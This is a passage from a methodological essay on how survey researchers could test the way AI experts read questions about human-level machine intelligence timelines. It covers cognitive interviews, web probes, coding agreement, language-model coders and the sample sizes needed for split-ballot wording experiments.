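3. Show the question with its full definition and the three empty boxes: "Please answer this as if it had arrived by email. Say everything that goes through your mind, even if it seems trivial."
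4. Stay quiet. After about ten seconds of silence, ask, "What are you thinking?" If the expert asks what the question means, reply, "Whatever it means to you," and make a note of what they asked.
5. When all three boxes are full, take the question off the screen and ask the probes in order.

| | Probe | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "In your own words, what was that question asking?" | To find out which parts of the definition the expert took in |
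| 2 | "What went through your mind as you chose the middle number?" | To hear about the estimate before suggesting any topic |
| 3 | "What did you take 'every task' to include?" | To learn the range of tasks |
| 4 | "Did any particular task seem hardest, or did you not think of one?" | To learn whether a hard case influenced the date |
| 5 | "Did you picture a machine with a body, software on its own, or nothing in particular?" | To learn whether physical work counts |
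| 6 | "Which people, if any, were you comparing the machines with?" | To learn the standard of performance |
| 7 | "Is your date for when someone could build these machines, when employers use them, or something else?" | To separate feasibility from adoption |
| 8 | "Suppose wiring a house counts as a task. Would you change any of your numbers?" | To find out whether the reading affects the date |

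The probes go from general to specific because each specific probe puts an idea into the expert's head. "Did you picture a machine with a body?" would be shorter than probe 5, but it would suggest an answer. Willis advises listing all the reasonable possibilities instead. These have to include "nothing in particular", because many experts won't have thought about whether the machine has a body. Probe 8 comes last because it explains part of the question. If the expert has already counted house wiring, the interviewer should ask about something the expert left out instead.

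Removing the question from the screen prevents the expert from rereading the definition and reciting it. It also makes the first probe partly a test of memory, so an expert who doesn't mention cost, for example, may still have considered it.

For questionnaires that people fill in themselves, Willis suggests saving the probes for the end, because interruptions make the test unrealistic. Willis also notes that by the end of a long survey, people may have forgotten what they were thinking and make something up. If there is only one question, the interviewer can probe straight after the answer, so the expert can finish undisturbed and still remember what they were thinking.

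Interviewers should also improvise when an expert says something puzzling. "Tell me more about that" is usually enough. They should give half the experts the fixed-years form, because the years printed on the form may affect what experts think the question means. For those experts, they should change the second probe to match.

### An invented interview and how to code it

The following interview is invented. The respondent is Ben from the earlier example, who gave HLMI a 10% chance in 10 years, 50% in 30 and 90% in 70. Suppose he works on speech recognition. The codes mostly come from the checklist of points on which people can read a question about human-level AI differently.

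| When | What Ben says | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | "Every task, better and cheaper. So when can it do my job, basically? The code, the papers." | Tasks: desk work |
| Thinking aloud | "Speech went from hopeless to good in about fifteen years. Call it thirty for the middle one." | Estimate: based on own field |
| Thinking aloud | "Ninety per cent, seventy. There's always a long tail." | Unclear |
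| After "Tell me more about the long tail" | "Oh, companies. Half of them are still running software from the nineties." | Adoption, for the 90% year |
| After probe 3 | "Anything people get paid for. At a computer, I mean." | Tasks: paid desk work |
| After probe 5 | "Just software. I wasn't thinking about robots." | Physical work: left out |
| After probe 6 | "People like me? I hadn't really thought about it." | Human comparison: none |
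| After probe 8 | "Wiring a house? Then fifty for the middle, not thirty." | Effect: 20 years later |

The coder starts by splitting the recording into statements with one idea each and noting when Ben made each one. The remark about his job is strong evidence of how he understood "every task", because he made it before anyone asked him anything. The remark about speech recognition is about how he estimated the date, not which event he had in mind, so it needs a separate code.

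"Long tail" could mean rare tasks or slow employers, and the coder shouldn't guess which. Ben's explanation suggests that his 90% year refers to adoption, while his 50% year seems to refer to feasibility. If so, a curve fitted to all three of his numbers would mix two milestones. But he gave this explanation only after a follow-up question, so he may have thought of it on the spot.

Ben's answers to probes 3 and 5 are more convincing because they agree with what he had already said. He had mentioned office work before the interviewer brought up machines with bodies; otherwise, "just software" would be weak evidence. When asked about the human comparison, he offers "people like me" but then admits that he hadn't thought about it, so the right code is that he had no comparison in mind. Recording "expert researchers" would attribute to him an interpretation he didn't have when he answered.

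The last statement shows that Ben's reading of the question affects his answer, since including physical work moves his 50% year from 30 years away to 50. Blair and Conrad distinguish between how often a problem occurs and how much it changes the answer. Another expert might leave out physical work and give the same date they would have given with it included, perhaps because they expect robots to catch up quickly.

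Two people should code every interview separately before comparing results, because the judges in Conrad and Blair's research agreed so little. Willis considers written notes sufficient for most question testing and warns that analysing recordings takes a lot of time. Recordings are worth that time here because the coders need to know whether the expert raised an idea before or after the interviewer mentioned it.

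### How many interviews to hold

A round of testing usually has 5 to 15 interviews, according to the University of Michigan's *Cognitive Interviews Best Practices* (2007). Willis thinks four can be enough at an early stage and that a round seldom needs more than 12 to 15. Rounds this small make sense for fixing a question, since researchers can repair the worst problem and test again. They make less sense for the HLMI question, because thousands of people have already answered it and the aim is to find out how they may have understood it.

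Blair and Conrad give a formula for the chance of finding a problem at least once. If p is the share of experts with a particular reading, d is the chance that the interviewer notices it when it occurs, and n is the number of interviews, then

P = 1 − (1 − d × p)ⁿ

Suppose that 10% of experts take the question to be only about office work, and that the interviewer always notices when one does. The chance that none of 15 interviewed experts reads it this way is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, so the interviewer has a 79% chance of discovering this reading. With 30 interviews, the chance rises to 96%.

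No interviewer notices everything, so the next table also shows what happens if interviewers notice a reading only half the time.

| Experts with the reading | Chance of noticing it when it occurs | 5 interviews | 15 interviews | 30 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 83% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 100% | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| 10% | 50% | 23% | 54% | 79% |
| 5% | 50% | 12% | 32% | 53% |

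Better probes can greatly reduce the number of interviews needed. If interviewers always detect how an expert reads a question, 29 interviews give a 95% chance of finding a reading that 10% of experts hold. If they miss that reading half the time, they need 59 interviews for the same chance. Interviewers may detect readings more reliably than usual among AI researchers, since Blair and Conrad cite evidence that more educated people give more useful reports of their thinking.

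Blair and Conrad also tested the effect of sample size with real interviews. They took 60 questions from established surveys and deliberately damaged the wording of each one. Ten interviewers then interviewed nine people each, using both thinking aloud and scripted probes, and the 90 interviews revealed 210 different problems. Blair and Conrad repeatedly drew smaller samples from the 90 to estimate how many problems a smaller study would have found. On average, five interviews revealed 47 problems and 15 revealed 94. It took 20 interviews to find half of the problems and 50 to find 80%.

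Small samples were better at finding the most serious problems than other problems, but still not reliable. Even with 25 interviews, about a fifth of the most serious problems had less than a 50% chance of being found. Some of the 210 problems may have been false alarms, and each extra interview would add more of them, so the experiment could exaggerate how much small studies miss. The experiment's questionnaire also had damage in every question, so it was not much like the single HLMI question, which its designers had already tested. The formula is probably a better guide for HLMI than the experiment is.

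Thirty interviews seem a reasonable minimum. Choosing the number in advance is safer than stopping once the last ten have produced nothing new, because ten interviews miss a reading held by 10% of experts 35% of the time, even if the interviewer notices everything. It is also safer to spread the interviews over two or three batches. If the first batch shows that roboticists read the question in an unexpected way, the next can include more of them.

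### Why interviews can't show how common a reading is

If 3 of 15 experts (20%) think only of office work, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all experts who do runs from 4% to 48%, even if the 15 were a random sample. If none of the 15 did, the share could still be as high as 18%. Estimating a share of about 20% to within five percentage points takes around 250 randomly chosen people, which is more practical with probes typed into an online survey than with interviews.

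Holding 250 interviews would solve only part of the problem. The team recruited people who were likely to read the question differently, so unusual readings will be more common among them than among researchers in general. Interviewers also get better at noticing a reading once they have come across it, so it seems to become more common as the study goes on.

The interview also changes how people read. Willis notes that thinking aloud takes more effort than just answering, and experts may read a definition more carefully with someone listening than they would halfway through a 15-minute survey. They might remember house wiring when a survey respondent would not. Interviews could therefore make careless readings look rarer than they are. For reasons like these, Willis warns against assuming that a problem found in 25% of test interviews will affect 25% of survey respondents.

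A single interview can still reveal one way of reading a question. If an expert says without prompting that HLMI means "when it can do my job", other experts probably read it that way too. The interviewer can also learn why the expert reads the question that way and which words led to it.

### How interviews go wrong

A probe can lead experts to report an interpretation they didn't have when they answered the survey question. If an interviewer asks whether they were thinking of robots, some will say yes because the probe has made them think of robots, or because yes is the easier answer. Coders can limit this problem by counting separately what experts said while thinking aloud, after an open probe, and after a specific probe. If no expert mentions adoption until probe 7 and half then choose it, the probe is a likely cause.

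Experts also make their reasoning sound neater than it was. Conrad and Blair warn that people who have nothing to report may rationalise or embellish when an interviewer presses them. An AI researcher who wrote 20 years because it felt right can easily come up with an argument about computing power afterwards. Someone who has given the same date in a dozen talks will repeat it and may not remember where it came from. It helps to ask experts what came to mind rather than why they gave their answer. If an expert's later explanation conflicts with what they said while thinking aloud, the earlier statement is usually the better evidence.

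Interviewers can also easily end up explaining the question. In an exchange from Conrad's slides, a respondent who babysits for two families doesn't know whether that is one job or two, and the interviewer explains that it counts as one job with two employers. This may help in an ordinary survey, and Conrad and a colleague have proposed that interviewers and respondents should work out the meaning together. But in a cognitive interview, once the interviewer has said that HLMI includes plumbing, nobody can find out what the expert would have assumed. Interviewers who work on AI are especially likely to explain, because a colleague's question about the definition of human-level AI will interest them.

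Thinking aloud can change an expert's answer as well as how they interpret the question. In studies Conrad and Blair cite, it sometimes made people worse at a task and sometimes better. So the dates experts give in these interviews shouldn't be added to the survey results or treated as better forecasts.

### What AI Impacts did

AI Impacts combined both methods when it tested its survey, asking respondents to talk aloud as they took it and to say what they thought the questions meant. Willis recommends telling respondents that somebody else wrote the questions, but these interviewers were running the survey and couldn't say that. Some respondents may therefore have been too polite to call a definition confusing.

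For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues report that they tested new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students. AI Impacts kept the questions about HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL), like most of the older ones, unchanged so that it could compare results between rounds. Changing the definition of HLMI in 2023 would have made it impossible to tell how much of the 13-year drop in its forecast date came from the new wording.

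But keeping a question also preserves its faults. Another question in the 2023 survey was how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with, for example, half as much funding. Far more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

Surveyors can improve a question without losing the comparison with earlier surveys. For two other questions in 2023, AI Impacts wrote a new version and randomly gave each respondent either the old or the new one. The new version of one question, on how much society should prioritise AI safety research, added an example concerning bias in AI models, which made no significant difference to the answers. A clearer version of the HLMI question could run alongside the old one in the same way.

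Neither the AI Impacts FAQ nor the main text of the 2024 preprint reports how many people took part in the test interviews or mentions published transcripts. The preprint covers the interview findings on HLMI and FAOL in one sentence, which raises possible misunderstandings about physical work and adoption. Readers can't tell how many test respondents understood the questions in these ways, or whether an interviewer had raised the subject first.

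If AI Impacts still has notes or recordings, they would be worth publishing with the respondents' permission. New interviews can show how researchers read the HLMI question now, but not what respondents pictured in October 2023, let alone in 2016.

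## Written probes and comments in a large survey

Researchers can estimate how common an interpretation of a question is by adding an interviewer's probes to the survey itself and having hundreds of respondents type their answers. This method, now called web probing, goes back to Howard Schuman, who proposed in 1966 that interviewers ask a random share of respondents an open follow-up question. In 2023, 1,714 people answered ESPAI's questions about HLMI, so probing a quarter of them would have reached more than 400.

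### Three kinds of probe

*Web probing* (Behr, Meitinger and colleagues, 2017), a set of guidelines from the German research institute GESIS, describes three kinds of probe. The last column of the table shows each one adapted to the HLMI question.

| Kind | Example from the guidelines | Version for HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | "What do you consider to be a 'serious crime'?" | "What do you take 'every task' to include?" |
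| Category selection | "Please explain why you selected 'completely agree'." | "Please explain why you chose 30 years for a 50% chance." |
| Specific | "Which type of immigrants were you thinking of when you answered the question?" | "Which tasks were you thinking of when you chose your 50% year?" |

The specific probe seems best for a timeline question because it asks what the expert had in mind. A comprehension probe invites a definition, which the expert may make up on the spot or copy from the question. A category-selection probe will mostly bring out beliefs about AI, such as "computing power keeps growing", which don't show what the expert counted as a task. It can still expose a misunderstanding that nobody suspected. In one international survey, web probing showed that many Mexican respondents had taken "social security benefits" to be about safety from crime.

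### Where to put a probe, and how many to ask

Behr and colleagues put each probe on its own screen, straight after the question. Behr et al. (2012) found that repeating the question and the respondent's answer on that screen produces more meaningful replies.

Putting the comment box on a separate screen also makes people less likely to skip the original question. In *How Much is a Box?*, Luebker (2021) tested both layouts in an experiment with 22,306 people on a German salary-comparison site. When the box was on the same screen as the question, about 3.7 people left the question unanswered for every useful comment. When the box was on the next screen, one extra person dropped out for every five comments. AI researchers paid $50 for a survey are probably less likely to drop out.

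Leaving a probe until the end of the survey is risky because other questions can influence what people report. Hadler (2025), in *Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing*, asked 2,184 people in Germany how satisfied they were with their lives and which aspects of life they had considered. Among those who gave a usable answer, 16% mentioned their relationship when the open probe came immediately, compared with 26% when it came later, after a question about relationships. Similarly, some ESPAI respondents would see a late probe about "every task" just after estimating when machines will be able to wire a house.

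An early probe may change later answers. For example, an expert who has just realised that HLMI would have to be able to do plumbing may answer later questions about HLMI differently. If researchers probe only a random part of the sample, they can measure this effect by comparing that part's later answers with everyone else's.

Behr and colleagues have used up to eight or nine probes in a 15-minute survey without trouble. Neuert and Lenzner (2021), in *Effects of the Number of Open-Ended Probing Questions on Response Quality*, compared 13 probes with 21. Answer quality was about the same, but the longer version took 22 minutes instead of 14. Its dropout rate was 18%, compared with 13% for the shorter version, but the difference was not statistically significant. Luebker points out that with only 120 completed questionnaires per version, the experiment had about a 21% chance of detecting a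 difference of that size. ESPAI already fills its 15 minutes, so one or two probes per person seems a sensible limit, though different people can get different probes.

### How typed answers compare with interviews

Typed answers reveal much the same problems as interviews. Lenzner and Neuert (2017), in *Pretesting Survey Questions Via Web Probing*, tested four questions about citizenship and national identity on 508 people online and 20 face to face. The two methods revealed nearly identical problems and led to the same rewording of all four questions.

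The results of the interviews and the online probes matched less closely on how common the problems were. About half of each group had thought of all kinds of elections when the question was about national ones, but 30% of interviewees said they didn't know the term "civil disobedience", compared with 5% online. Lenzner and Neuert suggest that interviewees often said they were unsure and then worked out a meaning, while people online typed only the meaning.

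Misreadings also tended to push answers in one direction. People thinking mainly of local elections, for example, gave more importance to voting rights for long-term residents who aren't citizens. Errors like this don't cancel out in a large sample. If experts who leave out physical work give earlier dates for HLMI, surveying more experts won't correct the average.

The main weakness of typed answers is that many are useless. In Lenzner and Neuert's survey, about 14% were blank, unintelligible, very short or copied from the web. In Hadler's, the figure for open probes was between 20% and 35%.

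Some of the usable answers may not be the respondents' own. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants from an online research platform had used language models to help answer open-ended questions. If an AI researcher did this, the answer might reflect the model's interpretation of the HLMI question rather than the researcher's.

Giving people a list of options to tick avoids most of these problems. Only 2% to 4% of Hadler's respondents gave an unusable answer to a tick-list. The options usually come from earlier interviews (Neuert, Meitinger and Behr, 2023, *Open-ended versus Closed Probes*). But a list also suggests answers. In Hadler's experiment, 49% ticked "relationship" as something they had considered, three times the share who typed it into a text box at the same point in the survey. Some of them had probably thought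 of their relationship but wouldn't have bothered to type it, and others probably ticked it because it sounded relevant. Researchers could give each format to a random half of the people they probe and publish both results.

### Coding the answers

Suppose AI Impacts had given each of the 1,714 HLMI respondents one of four probes at random, and one probe asked what kind of machine, if any, they had pictured. About 428 people would have seen that probe. If 30% of them typed nothing usable, about 300 answers would remain.

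Two people should code these answers separately. They need one code for answers that mention a robot body, one for answers that describe software alone, and one for answers that specify neither. The answer "Something much smarter than me" belongs in the last group, even if the coder suspects the respondent meant software.

Suppose both coders find a mention of a robot body in the same 50 answers, neither finds one in another 230, and each finds one in 10 answers where the other doesn't. They agree on 280 of the 300 answers, or 93%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most answers don't mention a robot and the coders would often agree by chance. Each coder marks 60 answers, or 20%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%.

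Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.933 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.79

A kappa of 0 means that the coders agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. In Hadler's study, kappa ranged from 0.78 to 1.00 for the individual themes. A low kappa usually means that the coders need clearer definitions or that the answers are too vague to code.

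### Estimating how common a reading is

After discussing the 20 disputed answers, the coders might settle on 60 that assume a robot body. The estimated share is 60 / 300 = 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 300) = 0.20 ± 0.045

or about 15% to 25%.

This interval accounts only for chance differences between the people who answered and a larger group like them. It leaves out the 128 people who saw the probe but typed nothing usable. The share would be 60 / 428 = 14% if none of them had pictured a robot, and 188 / 428 = 44% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows that persuading more people to answer may help more than probing a larger sample.

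The figure also depends on the coders' decisions. It would be 17% if they counted none of the disputed answers and 23% if they counted all of them. A tick-list might give a very different figure.

Researchers could also compare the HLMI dates given by people who pictured a robot with those given by everyone else. A difference wouldn't prove that picturing a robot changed people's answers, because roboticists are probably more likely to picture robots and may also have different beliefs about AI.

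### Language models as coders and interviewers

Two people can code 300 short answers, but LEAP's panelists wrote 1.7 million words in three waves. A language model could code all of this quickly, though early tests went badly. *A Pilot Test of AI Coding of Open-Ended Survey Responses* describes one in which the polling firm Langer Research gave Claude Opus 4 a set of 1,166 answers about Texas schools in the summer of 2025, along with the 45 categories its own analysts had used. The model's codes differed from the analysts' in at least one respect for 71% of the answers. For instance, it filed "sports" under food and nourishment, and "access to meals" under sports and graduation rates.

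This test was hard because the model got the names of the categories but no descriptions, and each answer could have several codes. At a 2025 conference of public opinion researchers, two other teams reported better results, with 75% and 76% agreement with human coders. Another speaker there found that the codes changed depending on the model, and also when the same tool coded the same data at a different time.

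Models have improved greatly since then, so these error rates are weak evidence of how well a current model would apply three clearly described codes. Researchers should still check any model's coding against human coding on a random sample of the answers. Raw agreement is not enough, because if a fifth of the answers mention a robot, a coder who never marks a mention will still be right 80% of the time.

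A check like this also lets researchers correct the estimate. Suppose it shows that the model marks 80% of the answers that mention a robot body and 10% of those that don't. If the model marks 20% of all the answers, the true share that mention a robot body is about (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 14%.

Researchers are also testing chatbots that read a typed answer and ask a follow-up question. A chatbot could have asked Ben, the invented interviewee, what he meant by a "long tail", which a fixed probe can't do. But it could also give him an idea he hadn't had by asking whether he meant jobs that need robots. It seems safer to limit a chatbot to neutral requests such as "Can you say more about that?" and to code the first answer separately from any later ones.

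### What AI Impacts and LEAP already have

AI Impacts has collected written comments for years. The questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) has two optional boxes after the three HLMI numbers, one for comments on "your interpretation of this question" and one for the considerations that were important. The same two boxes follow the questions about occupations. Write-in boxes were also common in the first round. Grace wrote in 2017 that the spreadsheet of results had 344 columns, more than half of them for write-in boxes.

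AI Impacts doesn't appear to have published an analysis of what these comments show about how people read the questions. The preprint on the 2023 round doesn't discuss the comments. An analysis would be valuable because, unlike new interviews, the comments were written at the time of the survey.

The comments can't show how common an interpretation of a question is. People who never noticed that "every task" is ambiguous have no reason to comment on it, so those who do comment are not typical. If 40 people wrote that they had left out physical work, we would know only that at least 40 had done so.

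The box about considerations may be more revealing, because people can show there how they read a question without meaning to. If someone estimating when full automation of labor (FAOL) would arrive wrote that unions would resist it, they were probably thinking about adoption. Many such comments would support one explanation AI Impacts has suggested for the 69-year gap. Mentions of physical work would be harder to interpret, because these respondents had just been thinking about surgeons and truck drivers.

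Grace says that AI Impacts changed the definition of HLMI for its first survey partly out of fear that people had taken earlier versions to mean a fairly low level of performance. Written comments could help show whether people read a definition that way, and whether a new one has fixed the problem.

LEAP has much richer material, but the Forecasting Research Institute's published analyses of it mostly concern why panelists expect what they do. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, an institute post on the fourth wave, uses panelists' explanations to show that people with similar forecasts can have very different reasons. Some panelists attributed the rapid building of data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues dramatically.

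The post doesn't report how panelists understood the questions, but someone could code the same explanations to find out. For example, LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work, so a panelist who gives slow progress in robotics as a reason for a late date has probably misread the definition. An explanation that doesn't mention robots is weaker evidence that the panelist read it correctly, because panelists have no reason to list everything they didn't consider.

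### What faulty answers reveal

Some answers are evidence of a misreading even without a comment. For example, the wording of the fixed-years form may have misled some of the 196 ESPAI respondents who gave lower probabilities for later dates. In the 2022 questionnaire, the form asks how likely it is that HLMI exists "in 10 years", "in 20 years" and "in 40 years". A respondent could take "in 20 years" to mean around that time rather than by then. The FAOL version says "within the next 10/20/50 years", which is clearer. If the wording caused this, falling probabilities should be more common for HLMI than for FAOL. But these answers don't show how respondents understood the capability level. A person who misunderstood the dates may have understood "every task", and some of the 196 may have been careless.

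Typing a calendar year instead of a number of years is a less harmful mistake, because analysts can usually recover the intended answer. But the correction Grace and colleagues used could occasionally go wrong. It applied to any number between 2000 and 3000, so it would turn a sincere answer of 2,500 years into 477.

The suspicious answers of 0% and 100% about the causes of AI progress are harder to interpret. Someone who thinks that halving funding would have made no difference should write 0, for no progress lost, but will write 100 if they think the question asks how much progress would remain. This misreading could explain many of the 100s, which are hard to believe if taken literally. Respondents who wrote 0 may have meant it, or they may have been hurrying. A respondent who wrote 100 for all five inputs is more likely to have reversed the scale than one who wrote it only once, and the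 comments after these questions may settle some cases.

Checks like these catch a misreading only when it leads to strange answers. Ben's answers of 10, 30 and 70 years would have passed all of these checks, even though he was thinking only of desk work.

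## Testing explanations with randomised wordings

Written comments might show that Ben and others like him had only desk work in mind, but not how much earlier this made their dates. Researchers can measure this with a split-ballot experiment, in which randomly chosen groups get different wordings of a question. Because the groups are random, they should hold much the same beliefs, so if their answers differ by more than chance can explain, the wording must be the cause.

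### What a split-ballot experiment proves

In a 1941 study, Rugg compared two versions of a question about free speech. One was whether the United States should "allow public speeches against democracy", and the other replaced "allow" with "forbid". *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports that 75% of respondents would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them. Later studies confirmed the pattern.

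Many people must treat forbidding something differently from not allowing it, even though the two sound like the same policy. If 54% would forbid the speeches, 46% would not. Adding the 75% who would not allow them gives 121%, so at least 21% would say no to both questions.

The experiment shows that changing one word moved the result by 21 percentage points, but it didn't test why. According to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010) reports that people commonly make a similar assumption, that extreme connotations are to blame.

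Fifty-eight years after Rugg's study, Holleman (1999) pointed out in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* that earlier findings didn't show where the difference arises. The wording might affect which attitude people call to mind, or only how they turn that attitude into a yes or a no. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'. An explanation for the forbid/allow asymmetry* supports the second explanation, concluding from experiments that people with similar attitudes translate them into answers differently. It also concludes that the two questions are equally valid, so neither 75% nor 54% is the true level of opposition.

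AI Impacts assigned ESPAI's questions about HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) to respondents at random, so they already amount to a split-ballot experiment. Something about the questions must therefore cause the gap between the dates. But the questions differ in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show which difference matters or which date is better.

### Wording tests in ESPAI

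AI Impacts regularly gives random groups different versions of a question to see whether apparently unimportant wording choices affect the answers. In 2023 it asked about human extinction in three ways. The table gives the results Grace and colleagues report, and its last column comes from their journal article.

| Probability of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from | Answers | Mean | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
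|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

The apparent doubling of the median exaggerates the effect of asking about loss of control. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median tends to jump from 5% to 10% once half of the group answers 10% or more. In the group asked about control, 51% did so, compared with 47% in the group asked the general question.

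The means are more informative, and they are in an impossible order. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The standard deviations were 23 percentage points for the general question and 26 for the one about control, so the standard error of the difference is

√(23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661) = 1.2 percentage points.

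The difference between the means is 3.2 points, or 2.7 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The means were in the same order in 2022, at 15.7% and 20.5%, though each came from only about 150 people. This may be an example of what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, in which people often find a specific story more believable than a general statement that includes it.

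The same survey therefore contains a much smaller version of the puzzle about HLMI and FAOL. In both cases, two random groups gave answers that no single person could consistently give. The wording about control raised the mean by a fifth, while the median wait for a 50% chance was 3.5 times as long for FAOL as for HLMI.

The mean was only 1.8 points lower with the 100-year limit, a difference small enough to be chance. Respondents may think that nearly all the danger falls within the next century, or they may have taken little notice of the limit.

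Adding an example about bias had no detectable effect on how much people wanted society to prioritise AI safety research. Half saw the new example alongside the usual four, and everyone answered on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more". With 1,329 answers, the p-value was 0.564, so a difference at least this large would arise more than half the time if the example had no effect.

The experiment was big enough for the lack of a clear effect to be informative. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −0.14 to +0.08 points on the five-point scale, so the example is unlikely to have moved the average by much. It may still have changed what people counted as safety research without changing how much of it they wanted.

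### An experiment on tasks and occupations

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL. It would start from the HLMI definition, keep the exception for jurors and the instruction to think about feasibility, and vary five things independently. ("Carry out" should replace "accomplish" throughout, because nobody accomplishes an occupation.)

| What varies | Half the respondents get | The other half get |
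|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | "Every task" | "Every occupation" |
| Disruption | The instruction to assume that science continues | No such instruction |
| Questions about jobs | ESPAI's questions about four jobs and the last job to go, before the main question | The same questions, after the main question |
| Physical work | "This includes physical as well as mental work." | No such sentence |
| Feasibility | "When could machines do this, even if nobody uses them?" beside the answer boxes | Answer boxes with no reminder |

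Five choices with two options each make 2⁵ = 32 versions of the question, and each respondent gets one of them at random.

The reminder is worth testing because experts could easily have forgotten the original instruction by the time they reach the FAOL question. Respondents read "Think feasibility, not adoption" in the definition of an automatable occupation, before the questions about particular jobs. The definition of FAOL comes after those questions and doesn't repeat the instruction. In the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022), the line after that definition asks in how many years people "expect full automation of labor".

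The sentence about physical work deliberately gives no example. Adding "This includes wiring a house" would make it clear that physical work counts, but it would also make people think of a difficult job. If they then gave later dates, either effect could be the reason.

Everyone should get the fixed-probabilities form, since the answer format also affects the date. The new questions shouldn't use the names "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor", because "full automation" may itself suggest adoption. Two more random groups should get the original HLMI and FAOL questions unchanged. Their answers would show whether the gap still exists, which isn't certain after three years of rapid progress, and whether the new versions reproduce it. If the original questions still give dates that differ 3.5-fold and the closest new versions differ only twofold, something the experiment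 left out, such as the names, must account for the rest.

### What each explanation predicts

Each of the proposed explanations for the gap predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | Change to the question | Effect on dates for tasks | Effect on dates for occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People allow for disruption unless told not to | Add the instruction that science continues | Earlier | Earlier |
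| People think of physical work only for occupations | Add the sentence on physical work | Later | None |
| People date adoption when asked about occupations | Add the reminder | None | Earlier |
| Questions about jobs make people think of hard cases | Put those questions first | Later | Later |
| People think an occupation is more than its tasks | Replace "task" with "occupation" | Not applicable | Later than for tasks, whatever else the question includes |

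In the last row, dates for occupations could also be later than dates for tasks because people are thinking about adoption or physical work. The difference supports the idea that an occupation is more than its tasks only if it remains among people who saw both the reminder and the sentence on physical work.

Several explanations may be right at once, and their effects can combine. Suppose the sentence on physical work makes dates for tasks 1.5 times as far away, the reminder makes dates for occupations 1.5 times closer, and asking about jobs first makes dates 1.5 times as far away. Together these would account for a 3.4-fold gap (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), which is nearly all of the observed gap.

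Some results would still be ambiguous. If putting the job questions first makes dates later, people may have thought harder about difficult work, or they may have stayed close to the number they had just given for the last job. Another group could name the hardest job to automate without giving it a date. If their main answers are just as late, staying close to an earlier number can't be the explanation.

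A reminder that has no effect would also be hard to interpret, because people may have already understood the question or may not have read the reminder. The interview probe about feasibility and adoption, placed after the main question, would help distinguish these two cases. Probes could also show whether the sentence on physical work changed what people pictured.

### How many people the experiment needs

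Analysts should compare the logarithms of the answers, because an extra 10 years is a large change to a forecast of 20 years but a small one to a forecast of 200. On a logarithmic scale, going from 20 years to 30 counts the same as going from 60 to 90, since both increase the forecast by half.

The number of people needed in each of two groups is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation of the log answers and d is the shift to detect, also in logs. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none. The 0.84 comes from asking for 80% power, which means finding a real shift of size d four times out of five.

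Suppose s is 0.5 in base-10 logs. About two-thirds of people would then answer within a factor of 3.2 of the typical answer, which means between 6 and 63 years if the typical answer is 20 years. This value of s is an assumption, and anyone planning the experiment should check it against the data AI Impacts has released. It fits the known 2023 results for FAOL, where the median answer for a 50% chance was 70 years and about 15% of people answered 20 years or less. On a bell curve, 15% of people are more than 1.04 standard deviations below the middle, which gives s = log₁₀(70 / 20) / 1.04 = 0.52.

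The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.176, so detecting a 1.5-fold shift takes

n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.031 = about 127 people per group.

For a twofold shift, d is 0.301 and n is about 43 people per group. A 1.5-fold shift is a sensible target because each cause would contribute roughly that much if three of them accounted equally for the gap. If all five did, each would contribute only about 1.3-fold, and the experiment would need around 330 people per group.

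The next table converts these figures into invitations, using the 15% response rate from 2023.

| Aim | Shift to detect | Respondents | Invitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test one change | Twofold | 86 | 570 |
| Test one change | 1.5-fold | 254 | 1,690 |
| Test five changes in five separate experiments | 1.5-fold | 1,270 | 8,470 |
| Test five changes in one crossed experiment | 1.5-fold | 254 | 1,690 |
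| Test whether a change affects tasks and occupations differently | 1.5-fold | 1,016 | 6,770 |

The crossed experiment needs far fewer people because everyone takes part in all five comparisons. To test the reminder, analysts compare the 127 people who saw it with the 127 who didn't. About half of each group got "task" and half got "occupation", and the other changes are split just as evenly, so they don't distort the comparison. The analysts then regroup the same 254 people to test the sentence on physical work. Only about eight people would see each of the 32 versions, but the analysts don't need to compare individual versions.

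This saving applies only to effects that are about the same in every version of the question. Two of the explanations predict something else, which statisticians call an interaction: physical work should matter for tasks but not occupations, and the reminder should matter for occupations but not tasks. To test the former, analysts have to work out

(effect of the sentence among people asked about tasks) − (effect among people asked about occupations).

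This calculation uses four groups, each with a quarter of the respondents, so the result has twice the standard error of an ordinary comparison in the same experiment. The standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many respondents, or 1,016.

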